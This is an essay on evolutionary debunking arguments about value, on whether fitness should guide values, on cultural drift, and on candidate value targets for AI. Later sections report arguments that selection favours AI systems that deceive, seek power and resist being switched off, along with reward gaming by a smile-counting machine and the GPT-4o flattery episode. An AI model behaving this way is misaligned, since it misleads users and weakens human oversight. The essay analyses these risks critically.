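Even if evolution can't show that fitness is good, it might show that people have no good reason to think anything else is. A mother is sure that her baby's suffering matters, but she would probably be just as sure if it didn't, because ancestors who didn't care about their babies' suffering left fewer descendants. Debunking arguments treat such a belief as unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. If these arguments work against ordinary values, they undermine the belief that pleasure and parental love are good, and someone might hope that fitness could take their place.

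### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) gave the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes to them. According to a realist, slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, however much they had reflected.

Street's first premise is that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures who saw a favour as a reason to harm whoever did it would not have left many descendants. Street thinks selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a chimpanzee seems to feel towards helping another that has groomed it, and that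 these tendencies later influenced the judgements of creatures who could talk and reflect. She doesn't claim that people inherit the judgements themselves. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that they had reason to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

Street admits that this history is partly speculative, but her argument depends only on its broad outline. Even Cofnas, who doubts that people inherited many specific moral rules, agrees that evolution shaped people's ordinary desires.

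Realists then have to explain how selection is related to the independent truths they believe in. Street compares the answer that there is no relation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, and there are so many possible values that selection is unlikely to have led people to the true ones by chance. Realists can object that people also steer, because they reflect on their values and reject some of them. Street accepts that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but argues that people can only test some of their values against others. Someone who gives up a prejudice against foreigners because foreigners suffer too is relying on the belief that suffering matters. If selection distorted all the values people started with, it also distorted the ones they use to correct the rest.

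Selection might instead have tracked the truth, so that ancestors who recognised what was really valuable had more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, the *adaptive link account*. On that account, a value judgement connects a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Parents who thought they should feed their children fed them, and more of those children survived. This explanation works whether or not the parents were right. Noticing a fire or a predator helped people survive because either could kill them, but an independent moral truth can't physically harm anyone. The simpler account also explains values that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. The tracking hypothesis has trouble explaining these because it relies on the judgements being true.

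Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking theories are flawed. But Street seems right that the adaptive link account explains at least as well why parents feed their children, and makes fewer assumptions.

### Whether agreement with the truth would be luck

Realists' best reply is to accept that selection didn't track moral truth, but deny that it would therefore be luck if our moral beliefs were true. The philosopher David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, such as the belief that one should feed one's children. If survival is good, what promotes it is usually good too, so the beliefs that selection favoured will tend to be true, even though our ancestors never detected moral truths. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* reply because a third thing,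 here survival, connects the beliefs with the truths.

Knut Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011) argues that the evolutionary dilemma poses no new problem for moral realists, whether or not pain really is bad. If pain is bad, selection led people to a true belief when it led them to think so. If it isn't, people's values are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken whatever Darwin had discovered.

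This reply can seem to assume what it sets out to prove. A sailor who has drifted for weeks could use the same reasoning to prove that he is in Bermuda, by assuming that Bermuda is wherever he landed. Defenders answer that any justification has to start from some assumptions. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they have seen, yet few people conclude that they should stop trusting their eyes.

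The reply shows that a realist can accept evolution without contradicting herself. It is less useful for deciding whose values are correct, because Street's lion-like people could give the same reply. They would assume that it is good for a strong male to replace his rivals' children with his own, and conclude that selection had led them to mostly true beliefs.

Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes the worry that it would equally undermine realism about reasons for *belief*. It seems much stranger to say that what the evidence gives us reason to believe depends on our attitudes than to say the same about values. Street thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief, so she would accept a conclusion her critics regard as absurd.

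### Street's view of value and pain

Street finds moral scepticism far-fetched and thinks people should give up realism instead. In her view, things became valuable because living creatures began to value them, and before that "nothing was valuable". On the version she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has this reason would survive a thorough comparison with her other values and the facts. People can still be mistaken about their reasons. For example, a man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse may hold other values that would lead him to change his mind if he thought them through.

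An evolutionary origin does not undermine values understood this way. Evolution helps explain why people have the attitudes they start with, and what is valuable for them depends on those attitudes, wherever they came from. A drawback of this view is that someone with cruel but perfectly consistent attitudes would be making no mistake. Gabriel raised the same difficulty about reflective preferences.

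Pain is the hardest case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She argues that if a sensation counts as pain partly because the creature feels an urge to make it stop, then its badness already depends on an attitude. If that urge is not part of what makes it pain, a man with a broken leg could take a drug that made him enjoy the sensation. He would still have reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is hard to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. Some patients do report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it.

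A realist can accept most of this. A newborn with colic has an urge to escape the pain but no opinions about value. The realist may claim only that the baby's pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it. So the two sides can agree that pain is bad for those who mind it, and they disagree mainly about what makes this true.

### An attempt to debunk partiality alone

Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* unable to choose between two principles that both seemed rational to him, pursuing one's own good and giving everyone's good equal weight (*universal benevolence*). *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) uses evolution to break the tie. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives. It explains universal benevolence less easily, because following that principle sometimes means giving up one's most important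 interests for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people discover the principle by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but people can now use it to grasp truths that never helped anyone survive, as they do in advanced mathematics.

If this argument works, it also helps *utilitarianism*, the theory that people should produce as much wellbeing as possible, counting everyone equally. Critics of utilitarianism often cite the intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. If selection produced that intuition without regard to its truth, they can't use it as evidence.

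The argument has a gap regardless of what wellbeing is. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that pure egoism escapes debunking just as well as pure impartiality. Selection should favour some mixture of looking after oneself and one's relatives. A man who cared about nobody else would neglect his children, so selection would be unlikely to produce his belief that only his own good matters. Crisp also suspects that most rational people find it self-evident that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If seeming self-evident on reflection is enough to support universal benevolence, it should also give some support to this belief.

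Crisp nevertheless leans more towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer than he once did. He imagines one planet where rational beings waste what is valuable for no reason, and another where rational beings give no special weight to their own good. He doubts the first group's rationality more. This gives some support to impartiality, but the support comes from thinking about the two principles and hardly at all from their evolutionary history.

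### Whether suffering is bad

Universal benevolence requires people to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge this, and Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that it defeats their argument. Few beliefs are easier to explain by selection than the belief that pain is bad, for much the reason Spencer gave. So if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad.

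Some views of the good life would pass this test, such as the view that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation or celibate union with God, because it is difficult to see how selection could have favoured either. A utilitarian who trusted only views that pass the test might have to promote celibacy for everyone equally.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if every theory of wellbeing is open to debunking, none has an advantage, and people can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane replies with the example of a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe he is great only because somebody brainwashed them. They should stop believing that he is great, and it would be absurd for them to go back to arguing about what makes him great.

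Kahane also argues that any defence of the belief that pain is bad will also support partiality. Someone might say that selection made people think pain is bad, but that reason independently confirms it. A father could likewise say that reason confirms he owes more to his daughter than to a stranger. And if a third-factor reply may assume that pain is bad, another may assume that parents have special duties.

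Kahane seems right about this argument, though the belief that pain is bad could still differ in other ways from the belief that one has a duty to one's daughter. One possible difference is that people know directly how pain feels and may think they can simply tell that it is bad. Kahane answers that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad. His distinction is reasonable, but appealing to direct experience is probably still the best way to treat pain as special, because a duty to one's daughter isn't a sensation. Anyone who makes this appeal has to accept that a belief can be justified even though selection explains why people hold it, and that would remove de Lazari-Radek and Singer's reason for dismissing partiality.

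In a 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered that the belief that pain is bad would add no evolutionary advantage, because pain already makes people avoid it. A belief that incest is wrong, by contrast, might restrain those who feel tempted. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, finds this contrast unconvincing because most people already feel disgust at incest and a few people seek out pain. More importantly, a belief can come from evolution without being useful in itself. If selection gave people a dislike of pain, and that dislike led them to believe that pain is bad, the belief still has a cause unrelated to whether it is true.

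### Jaquet's hybrid theory

Jaquet tries to rescue the case for utilitarianism by treating morality and wellbeing differently. He accepts that universal benevolence is an objective truth that people discover by reasoning, but holds that what is good *for* a person depends on her own attitudes. According to the desire theory, pain is bad for her because she wants to avoid it. Selection gave her that desire, and she knows she has it, so her belief that pain is bad for her is true. If selection had made people want pain, pain would have been good for them, and they would have known that too.

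The obvious objection is that the desire theory makes one claim that doesn't depend on anybody's desires, which is that getting what one wants is good. Kahane could ask where that belief came from. Jaquet doubts that selection produced it, since creatures who want food will look for food whether or not they want their desires satisfied. He thinks people noticed that they wanted pleasure and health, came to believe these were good, and then generalised. He admits that this is speculative.

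The argument is also close to circular. Kahane is attacking the beliefs that pleasure and health are good, and on Jaquet's account those beliefs withstand the attack only if wellbeing depends on people's attitudes. They therefore can't be the main evidence that wellbeing depends on attitudes.

An argument from the philosopher Peter Railton gives Jaquet better evidence. Railton thought it would be intolerable to say that something was good for a person if it could never attract her, even when she was rational and well informed. Morality seems different, because we can see that what the murderer Charles Manson did was wrong without knowing what he wanted and enjoyed, though we would need to know this to find out whether his way of life was good for him. This gives Jaquet a reason for his division other than avoiding Kahane's objection.

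His theory therefore offers a plausible account of why suffering is bad, but it doesn't resolve Crisp's doubts about impartiality. It also defends a different kind of wellbeing, since satisfying a desire need not add to anyone's subjective wellbeing. If a nobleman's deepest wish is for his bloodline to continue, the desire theory implies that its continuation is good for him, even if he dies believing that it has ended. Jaquet's other option, which is closer to felt wellbeing, is that wellbeing is pleasure, and that pleasure is a favourable attitude to something, such as the sensation of a massage.

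### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask what these arguments mean for people who have to choose values for an AI system. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should stop relying on the belief, though it could still be true. (It is true, since one species grows wild in the north-west.)

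An engineer who suspects that natural selection has acted on her like the pill has a reason not to build her own values into a powerful system. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true would not escape an argument that debunks all values, because the judgement that it should do so is also a value judgement. If such an argument succeeded, nobody could even make a reasonable guess about what values to choose. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible, but that narrower ones could still matter. For example, an argument that discredited people's bias against animals or digital minds might change whose preferences the system ought to consider.

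The problem is more serious if moral truths are independent of people's attitudes, because a successful debunking argument may then leave the engineer with no values she can justify. If moral truths depend on attitudes, she can accept Street's whole argument and still have something to aim at. Dale and Saad warn against adopting the second view just because it would make the task easier, since that is no evidence that the view is true. People who hold this view also usually present it as a fact about morality that is true whatever anyone thinks, so they too may have to explain how evolved minds could know it.

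Evolution is still relevant on the second view. Suppose that moral truth is whatever people would believe after full reflection, and that someone now thinks wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up this belief after learning how it evolved, it is mistaken by that standard. Similarly, a system designed to follow human preferences may have to consider debunking arguments, because people may want it to take account of where their values came from.

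The effect of a debunking argument also depends on how the engineer deals with uncertainty. If she follows the moral theory she finds most credible, the argument can change her choice only by making a different theory the most credible. If she weighs each theory by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake, even a modest loss of confidence in one theory could change her choice.

A capable AI system may also come across these arguments itself. Dale and Saad recommend that it err towards changing its values too little, and in a way that people can later correct. A system that was safe until it argued itself out of caring whether people die could do permanent damage. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian,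 a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common sense. The copies read invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has a discreditable origin, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget.

The proposal is a conjecture that Dale and Saad think researchers should test. The same bad argument might mislead three copies of one model, even if they talk differently. Caution can also do harm, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that doing nothing may be dangerous for a car on a motorway. But their advice is sensible for anyone who is more sure of a value than of the argument debunking it. Few people are as sure of any theory of evolution and knowledge as they are that killing someone for a small budget increase is wrong.

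### Why fitness does not take the place of debunked values

Street's argument doesn't support the conclusion that spreading genes is what really matters. If people love their children only because love spread genes, that is at most a reason to doubt that love is a guide to what is valuable. Similarly, someone who learns that a pill made her believe baobabs come from Australia should stop trusting that belief, but it would be very odd for her to conclude that baobabs must come from wherever the pill was made.

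Kahane stresses that debunking a belief removes its justification without showing that it is false, and that a rival view gains no support merely by avoiding debunking. The view that fitness, or spreading genes, is good in itself might well avoid debunking, because selection probably didn't instil it. Hardly anyone holds this view, and the experiments on moral judgement suggest that people's intuitions don't include it. But there are endless other beliefs that selection didn't instil, including one of Street's examples, that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

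The case for fitness would still need positive support, most likely from values people already hold. Most people who find the idea attractive probably start from the worth of survival, or from love of their children and pride in their family. If evolution discredits these values, they can't support fitness. If it doesn't, they don't need fitness to justify them, since a mother can see why her baby matters without a theory about genes. Enoch's assumption that survival is somewhat good doesn't help much either. He uses it to defend realism without proving it, and a person can survive for a long time without passing on any genes.

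On Street's view, fitness could be valuable for a person whose attitudes favoured it after reflection, as the nobleman's might. But people's attitudes don't have to favour fitness just because selection helped to cause them. A stepfather may learn that parental love evolved because it helped people spread their genes, and realise that his stepdaughter doesn't carry his. If he still loves her as much as before, her happiness matters by his own standards, and he has found no reason to care about his genes.

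## Whether values that ignore fitness can last

A person can reject every argument that fitness is good and still have a reason to take it into account. A stepfather who doesn't care about passing on his genes may hope that people in a thousand years will still love children who aren't biologically theirs. Whether they do depends partly on who has descendants between now and then, and on what those descendants learn to value.

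### Hanson's prediction about descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson predicts that with enough further selection, people's descendants will know directly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. Such an abstract goal would help these descendants in varied and changing surroundings, because they could work out what served it in each new setting.

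Hanson thinks this holds whether the descendants are biological or artificial, and under almost any political system. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people good at winning its approval. He accepts that some people don't care about this competition and would rather pursue the values they already have, but then people like them will make up a shrinking part of the future. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer long-term descendants as a result helps civilisation now, but leaves fewer people inclined to build the next one.

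The claim about influence is more secure than the claim about what descendants will want. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if technology and society stayed as they are. People might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control, or a culture that opposed birth control might spread before genes had time to change. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who see large families as a blessing from God and whose women had nine children on average, according to research from 1953. They didn't need any interest in gene copies to have large families. Hanson's prediction holds only if people's surroundings change so much that no such simple motive keeps working.

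### Two groups with different birth rates

Suppose two groups start with 1,000 people each. Couples in the first average 1.5 children, and couples in the second average 3. Assume also that every child grows up, marries within the group and keeps the parents' values. Each generation of the first group is then three-quarters the size of the previous one, while each generation of the second is 1.5 times the size. After three generations, the first group has about 422 people and the second has 3,375, about eight times as many.

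Children often don't keep their parents' values, though. Hanson himself observes in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have consistently changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved. Suppose a quarter of the children born in the second group adopt the first group's values and have small families themselves. The second group has 1,500 children and loses 375, which leaves 1,125. The first has 750 and gains 375, which also makes 1,125. The groups stay equal in size for as long as a quarter of the second group's children leave in each generation.

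| Children who leave the large-family group | Small-family group after three generations | Large-family group after three generations | Small-family share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 422 | 3,375 | Close to zero |
| 10% | 932 | 2,460 | 20% |
| 25% | 1,424 | 1,424 | 50% |
| One third | 1,578 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 1,688 | 422 | Nearly everyone, in a shrinking population |

With these birth rates, even a modest rate of conversion keeps the small-family group from disappearing. If one in three children from the large-family group switches, the small-family group can outnumber the other two to one indefinitely. But if more than a third leave, the large-family group can't replace itself, and both groups eventually die out.

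Hanson warns that people mistakenly think they are winning at cultural evolution if any part of their behaviour is spreading. If someone's actions make the colour purple more popular, but whatever led her to promote purple is dying out, purple will eventually decline too. In this last case, small-family values could likewise gain ground for several generations while using up the supply of potential converts.

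A constant rate of conversion is also a strong assumption. Families whose children stay will make up a growing share of the large-family group, and if they pass on whatever makes children stay, fewer will leave. Conversion can also go the other way. Bostrom points out that a group that loses some of its children to other values needs at least as many converts in return.

### Cultural drift and Hanson's remedies

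Hanson now thinks the world's dominant culture is losing this competition. He argues in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026) that cultures stay adapted only if there are many of them, the worse ones fail, and conditions don't change too fast. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which often faced war, famine and disease. They have since merged into a few world cultures, so rich and peaceful that they almost never die. Conditions also change faster, with the economy doubling every 20 years instead of every thousand. Business practices still adapt well, because firms can try different ones and fail. Basic values can't vary so easily, because communities punish people who depart from them. These values keep changing anyway, often because activists campaign for it, and little removes the changes that make a culture less able to last. Hanson calls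 this *cultural drift*, and his clearest example is falling fertility.

Hanson expects insular religious groups to take over. The Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are doubling in number every 20 years. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, so at that rate they would need nearly 300 years to reach eight billion, and they would have to maintain their birth rate and keep their children in the community throughout. Hanson compares these groups to the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries. But much of that growth came from converts, so it is also evidence that values can spread without an unusually high birth rate. A reader of *Hanson-Caplan*, Hanson's conversation with the economist Bryan Caplan, noticed that Caplan thought Western culture was winning because it is better, while Hanson expected groups with more children to replace it.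 For some time, Western culture could win converts abroad even as these groups outgrew it at home.

*Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* lists three "weakly promising" remedies, each of which Hanson calls a long shot. A large state could adopt a goal that its citizens regard as sacred and that only a capable civilisation could reach, such as having a million people live in space. To pursue it, the state would need a very competent form of government, such as *futarchy*, in which the government adopts the policies that speculative markets indicate would work. Alternatively, smaller groups could make their own adaptive success the goal and reward their leaders whenever market forecasts of how the group would be doing in a few centuries improved. Or profit-seeking companies could run more of life. For example, parents might receive a share of the taxes that their children will pay as adults and sell it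 to investors, who would then have a stake in how the children turned out.

Only the remedy for smaller groups requires people to value something like fitness for its own sake. The others are meant to get people with different aims to behave in ways that last. Hanson notes in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* that earlier advocates of deliberately managing culture, such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, had no concrete way to stop the managers from serving themselves. Hanson intends his markets to do this, although nobody has tested whether traders can forecast a group's success centuries ahead.

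He has also suggested, in *Cultural Scope*, that large-scale culture should settle fewer aspects of behaviour, so that more could vary locally. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* proposes letting capitalism shape the cultures of AI systems. Laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that "adaptive" has several meanings in this proposal. An AI system that earns money for its owner will spread, but may do nothing to help people have children. One reader thought the obvious adaptation would be for AI systems to cut people out altogether. These objections seem right, and Vidal likewise warns that anyone who appeals to fitness has to state whose fitness they mean.

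### Bostrom's case for controlling selection

Bostrom agrees that competition could favour beings with very different values from ours, but treats this as a reason to control competition. He argues only against the confidence that evolution must lead somewhere good, and doesn't claim to know where it will lead. Evolution on Earth has produced minds, but this is weak evidence that it usually does. Even if life almost always died out before producing minds, anyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where minds had evolved.

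He describes two ways things could go wrong, both involving *uploads*, which are working copies of human minds in computers. In the first, uploads save money by hiring specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The most efficient arrangement of software might not be conscious at all. If so, society would be enormously rich and complex but have no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

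In the second, the workers are conscious but never stop working. Enjoying humour, friendship, art and games may not be adaptive for an upload. Uploads could also copy themselves so quickly that their numbers doubled within days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall to the cost of keeping a worker running, and a welfare programme that guaranteed more would soon go bankrupt.

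Some pleasures might survive as ways of showing off. People may dance and tell jokes partly to display their health or intelligence, and uploads might need to display their abilities too. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve many pleasures. Uploads don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, just as a bank today checks a customer's financial statements instead of judging wealth by an expensive watch. Showing off can also take the form of pure waste, such as the public destruction of wealth in some ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people.

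Bostrom rejects the idea that fitter beings would deserve the world more. If a plague killed every mammal, he argues, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should think their victory was good. He calls beings whose lives contain what we value *eudaemonic*. Even if their numbers did not fall, he would count it as a disaster if they became a shrinking fraction of the population, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported many more good lives.

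Bostrom's remedy is to change which traits are fit. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidise minds that keep them, so that eudaemonic beings could still afford to live and reproduce. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution for long. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. He admits that a singleton could also become a permanent worldwide tyranny.

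Hanson considers a similar solution, stopping or greatly slowing evolution, but rejects it because he expects that a civilisation that did this would slowly rot. Bostrom dislikes a frozen society too, and his singleton could allow experiments and intervene if they went badly. In a note added to his post, Hanson accepts that there may be stable conditions under which maximising reproduction happens to serve other values, though he thinks they would be hard to maintain. Bostrom's singleton would exist to maintain them. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether any government could do this for a very long time without unacceptable harm, and no government has lasted long enough to provide much evidence.

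### Competition among AI systems

Bostrom's examples depend on technology that doesn't exist, but Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects similar pressures on AI systems that companies and armies build. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Developers make many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. An AI generation could last minutes instead of decades.

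Hendrycks imagines a careful company that tells its system never to break the law and a less careful one that tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. He expects selection to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and make themselves difficult to switch off. He calls such systems selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense. Like parasites, they "need not intend to maximize their fitness". Hanson, by contrast, predicts that descendants, including artificial ones, will knowingly value having more descendants.

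How far selection will favour these traits depends on who does the selecting. Customers also prefer useful systems, and Hendrycks accepts that usefulness helps a system spread. But he worries that seeming useful helps too, and that the people choosing will find it harder to tell the difference as systems come to know more than they do. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a danger that doesn't require deceptive systems. Governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work and take part. If machines do everything better, organisations that insist on keeping humans may lose to those that replace them.

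Hendrycks disagrees with some technologists who welcome AI replacing humanity as the next step in evolution. He argues that evolution isn't good even for the creatures it produces, because competitors waste resources on arms races and the selfish exploit the generous. He wants people to counteract selection by carefully designing AI systems' motives, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

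### A goal, a constraint or a threat

Readers could draw three conclusions from these forecasts: that fitness should be the goal, that it limits which other goals can last, or that people should bring selection under control. The forecasts on their own don't support the first. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson that predicting what we will do can't show what we should do. Hanson had already argued in *Neo Social Darwinism* that any concrete claim about what is good is equally open to the charge of committing a naturalistic fallacy. That may answer Moore, but the reader was asking for a reason to value what wins, and Bostrom's plague shows why winning is not itself a reason to value something.

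In his considered position, Hanson lets people start from whatever they want to promote after they die, which need not be fitness. Wilson, by contrast, made the survival of the gene pool a cardinal value. Hanson's condition is that people must then promote things that will last and will tend to support their goal. He accepts that durable objects and long-term contracts can help, but thinks they have little influence over very long periods. Someone who wants people to be playing string quartets in 500 years should therefore ask who will teach whom to play, and whether the people who care about music will have children or pupils.

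This supports treating fitness as a constraint, but a looser one than Hanson's talk of maximising descendants suggests. The musicians don't need more children than everyone else if they keep attracting other people's children. The constraint also doesn't apply to people who care only about lives now and in the near future. Hanson compares them to a drug addict who seeks pleasure today and will probably die in a few months, but the addict loses years of his own life. Someone who has been happy for 80 years loses none of that happiness if her values disappear 300 years later. The theory that humanity wants subjective wellbeing doesn't require the people who want it to prevail.

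Hanson adds that people are bad at telling powerful means from ultimate ends, so evolving well will seem much like an end in itself to those who follow his advice, which is a good reason for them to be careful. He fears that the world may lose democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, and advises people who value these to build them into cultures that can last. A group that doubled its birth rate by keeping its daughters out of school would last longer, but it would give up gender equality, one of the things it was trying to save. Its members could notice this only if they remembered that survival was supposed to be a means of preserving those values.

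The conclusion that people should control selection needs two further premises. The first is that what unguided selection would remove is worth keeping, which most people will accept if it means consciousness, friendship and play. The second, that controlling selection would do less harm than leaving it alone, is much less certain, because Bostrom's remedy could produce a tyranny with no rivals to bring it down. Smaller measures, such as paying parents more or making AI developers liable for damage, also change what succeeds and carry less risk, but by Bostrom's reasoning a country that adopted costly measures would fall behind if other countries did not.

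A person can accept both that fitness is a constraint and that selection is a threat. *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society* (2014) opens with a 1979 passage by the biologist Richard Alexander, who wrote that people should find out what their genes have been doing so that they can decide "to what extent we wish to go along". People who decide not to go along can try to change the conditions under which their values compete. A couple who want two children and a world that still has string quartets don't need to want six children, but they have a reason to care whether other people can afford to have children and whether those children will learn the violin.

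## Fitness, wellbeing and evolved motives as targets for AI

People who want to protect their values from selection could ask AI systems to help, but they would first have to say which values to protect. Hardly anyone suggests fitness. The main proposals are that AI systems should aim at happiness, people's evolved motives, what people would want on reflection, or the norms that suit each system's job. All these proposals assume that at least some human values survive the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad examine.

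### Happiness and the signs of happiness

In 2002 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making human happiness the basic goal of superintelligent machines. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines, which would be rewarded for signs of happiness and punished for signs of unhappiness.

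Yudkowsky objected that a machine could maximise the signs of happiness without making people happy. In Heylighen's (2026) retelling in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, happy people tend to smile, so the machine might measure its success by counting smiling faces. The most efficient way to raise the count would be to fill the universe with smileys built out of molecules. Hibbard answered that a machine that reduced happiness to smileys would hardly be intelligent.

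Hibbard is probably right that such a machine would know the difference between a smiley and a happy person. But that knowledge wouldn't help if its reward depended on smiles. Similarly, a pupil who memorises the answers to a test may know that her teacher wanted her to understand the subject.

A better detector would solve only part of the problem. Even if the machine could measure happiness directly in people's brains, it would have no reason to favor happiness from friends over the same amount from an electrode, which might be easier to provide. Most people would be appalled if it chose the electrode, but someone who believes that only felt wellbeing matters could reply that nothing had gone wrong.

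A much milder version of the first problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes in training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

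The thumbs-up reward was only one of several changes, so it may not have caused the whole problem. It also measures momentary approval, which is much narrower than happiness. A man whose chatbot praises his foolish business plan may click thumbs-up today and lose his savings next year. A system designed to improve his satisfaction with life would have warned him. The episode is therefore evidence against using quick approval to measure wellbeing, but hardly any evidence against wellbeing as a goal. However, quick approval is easy to collect, and nobody can wait 20 years to find out whether an answer improved someone's life.

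### Evolved motives as a definition of human values

The AI researcher Roger Dearnaley proposes evolved motives as the target in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a December 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong. He imagines AI systems that already want to learn what people value and ask for a definition of "human values" to guide their research. He would tell them that human values are people's evolved adaptations about which outcomes to prefer, including a liking for flowers, seashores, temperatures around 24°C, truth, honesty and a certain amount of freedom. Fitness explains why people have these preferences but isn't itself one of them.

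Dearnaley likes this definition because evolutionary psychologists try to explain why people value things and predict when those values will misfire. The definition also means that AI systems don't have to solve moral philosophy first. He admits that much of the field consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, so the systems would start from evolutionary psychology but have to do most of the research themselves.

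Some of the adaptations serve the individual and close relatives, such as the desire for all the money in every bank vault in town. The others are compromises that let people live together, such as the expectation that society will punish anyone who takes that money. Dearnaley compares an AI system to a beaver's dam, which selection shaped to benefit the beavers that build it. A dam serves one family, but people live in large groups of non-relatives and have evolved a sense of fairness, so he thinks an AI system should serve everyone roughly equally.

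He expects human values to give only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. Nearly everyone ranks human survival above extinction, but people's shared adaptations don't determine exactly how much individual freedom to give up for a more cohesive society. Many different goals for an AI system would fit such an ordering, though maximising paperclips at everyone's expense would not.

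This definition leaves out much of what people learn to care about. A violinist's devotion to string quartets is not an adaptation, even if it draws on several. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, instead defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is roughly its estimate of how rewarding different situations will be. Under that definition, the violinist's love of quartets could count as a value just as much as her love of sugar.

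### When evolved motives misfire

Dearnaley expects AI systems to consider what to do about people whose love of sugar and fat leads to diabetes. The systems could respect the craving and let people eat themselves to death. They could follow the values people would have if they had evolved for modern life, or compromise between the two. Or they could invent better versions of Ozempic, a diabetes drug that also reduces appetite.

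Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle which to choose, but he observes that societies already decide according to the stakes. They let people do as they like when little is at stake, and add warning labels, then nagging and shame, as the stakes rise. Most people want some of this help, because they like sugar but don't want to die. Dearnaley thinks that overriding an instinct after reflection is itself an adaptive habit in an intelligent species, so he would ask AI systems to discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. This is close to extrapolated volition, the proposal he set out to replace. A commenter pointed this out, and Dearnaley agreed that his title had oversimplified.

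He adds his own condition that people should imagine being "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. This is risky because it reintroduces fitness as a standard, and by that standard a couple who use contraception all their lives behave far less adaptively than a grandfather who eats too much cake. As Bostrom suggested, humans might come to dislike contraception if they had longer to evolve in a world with it. An AI system that took "more evolved" seriously could conclude that couples should want what their better-adapted descendants would want, and try to talk them out of using contraception.

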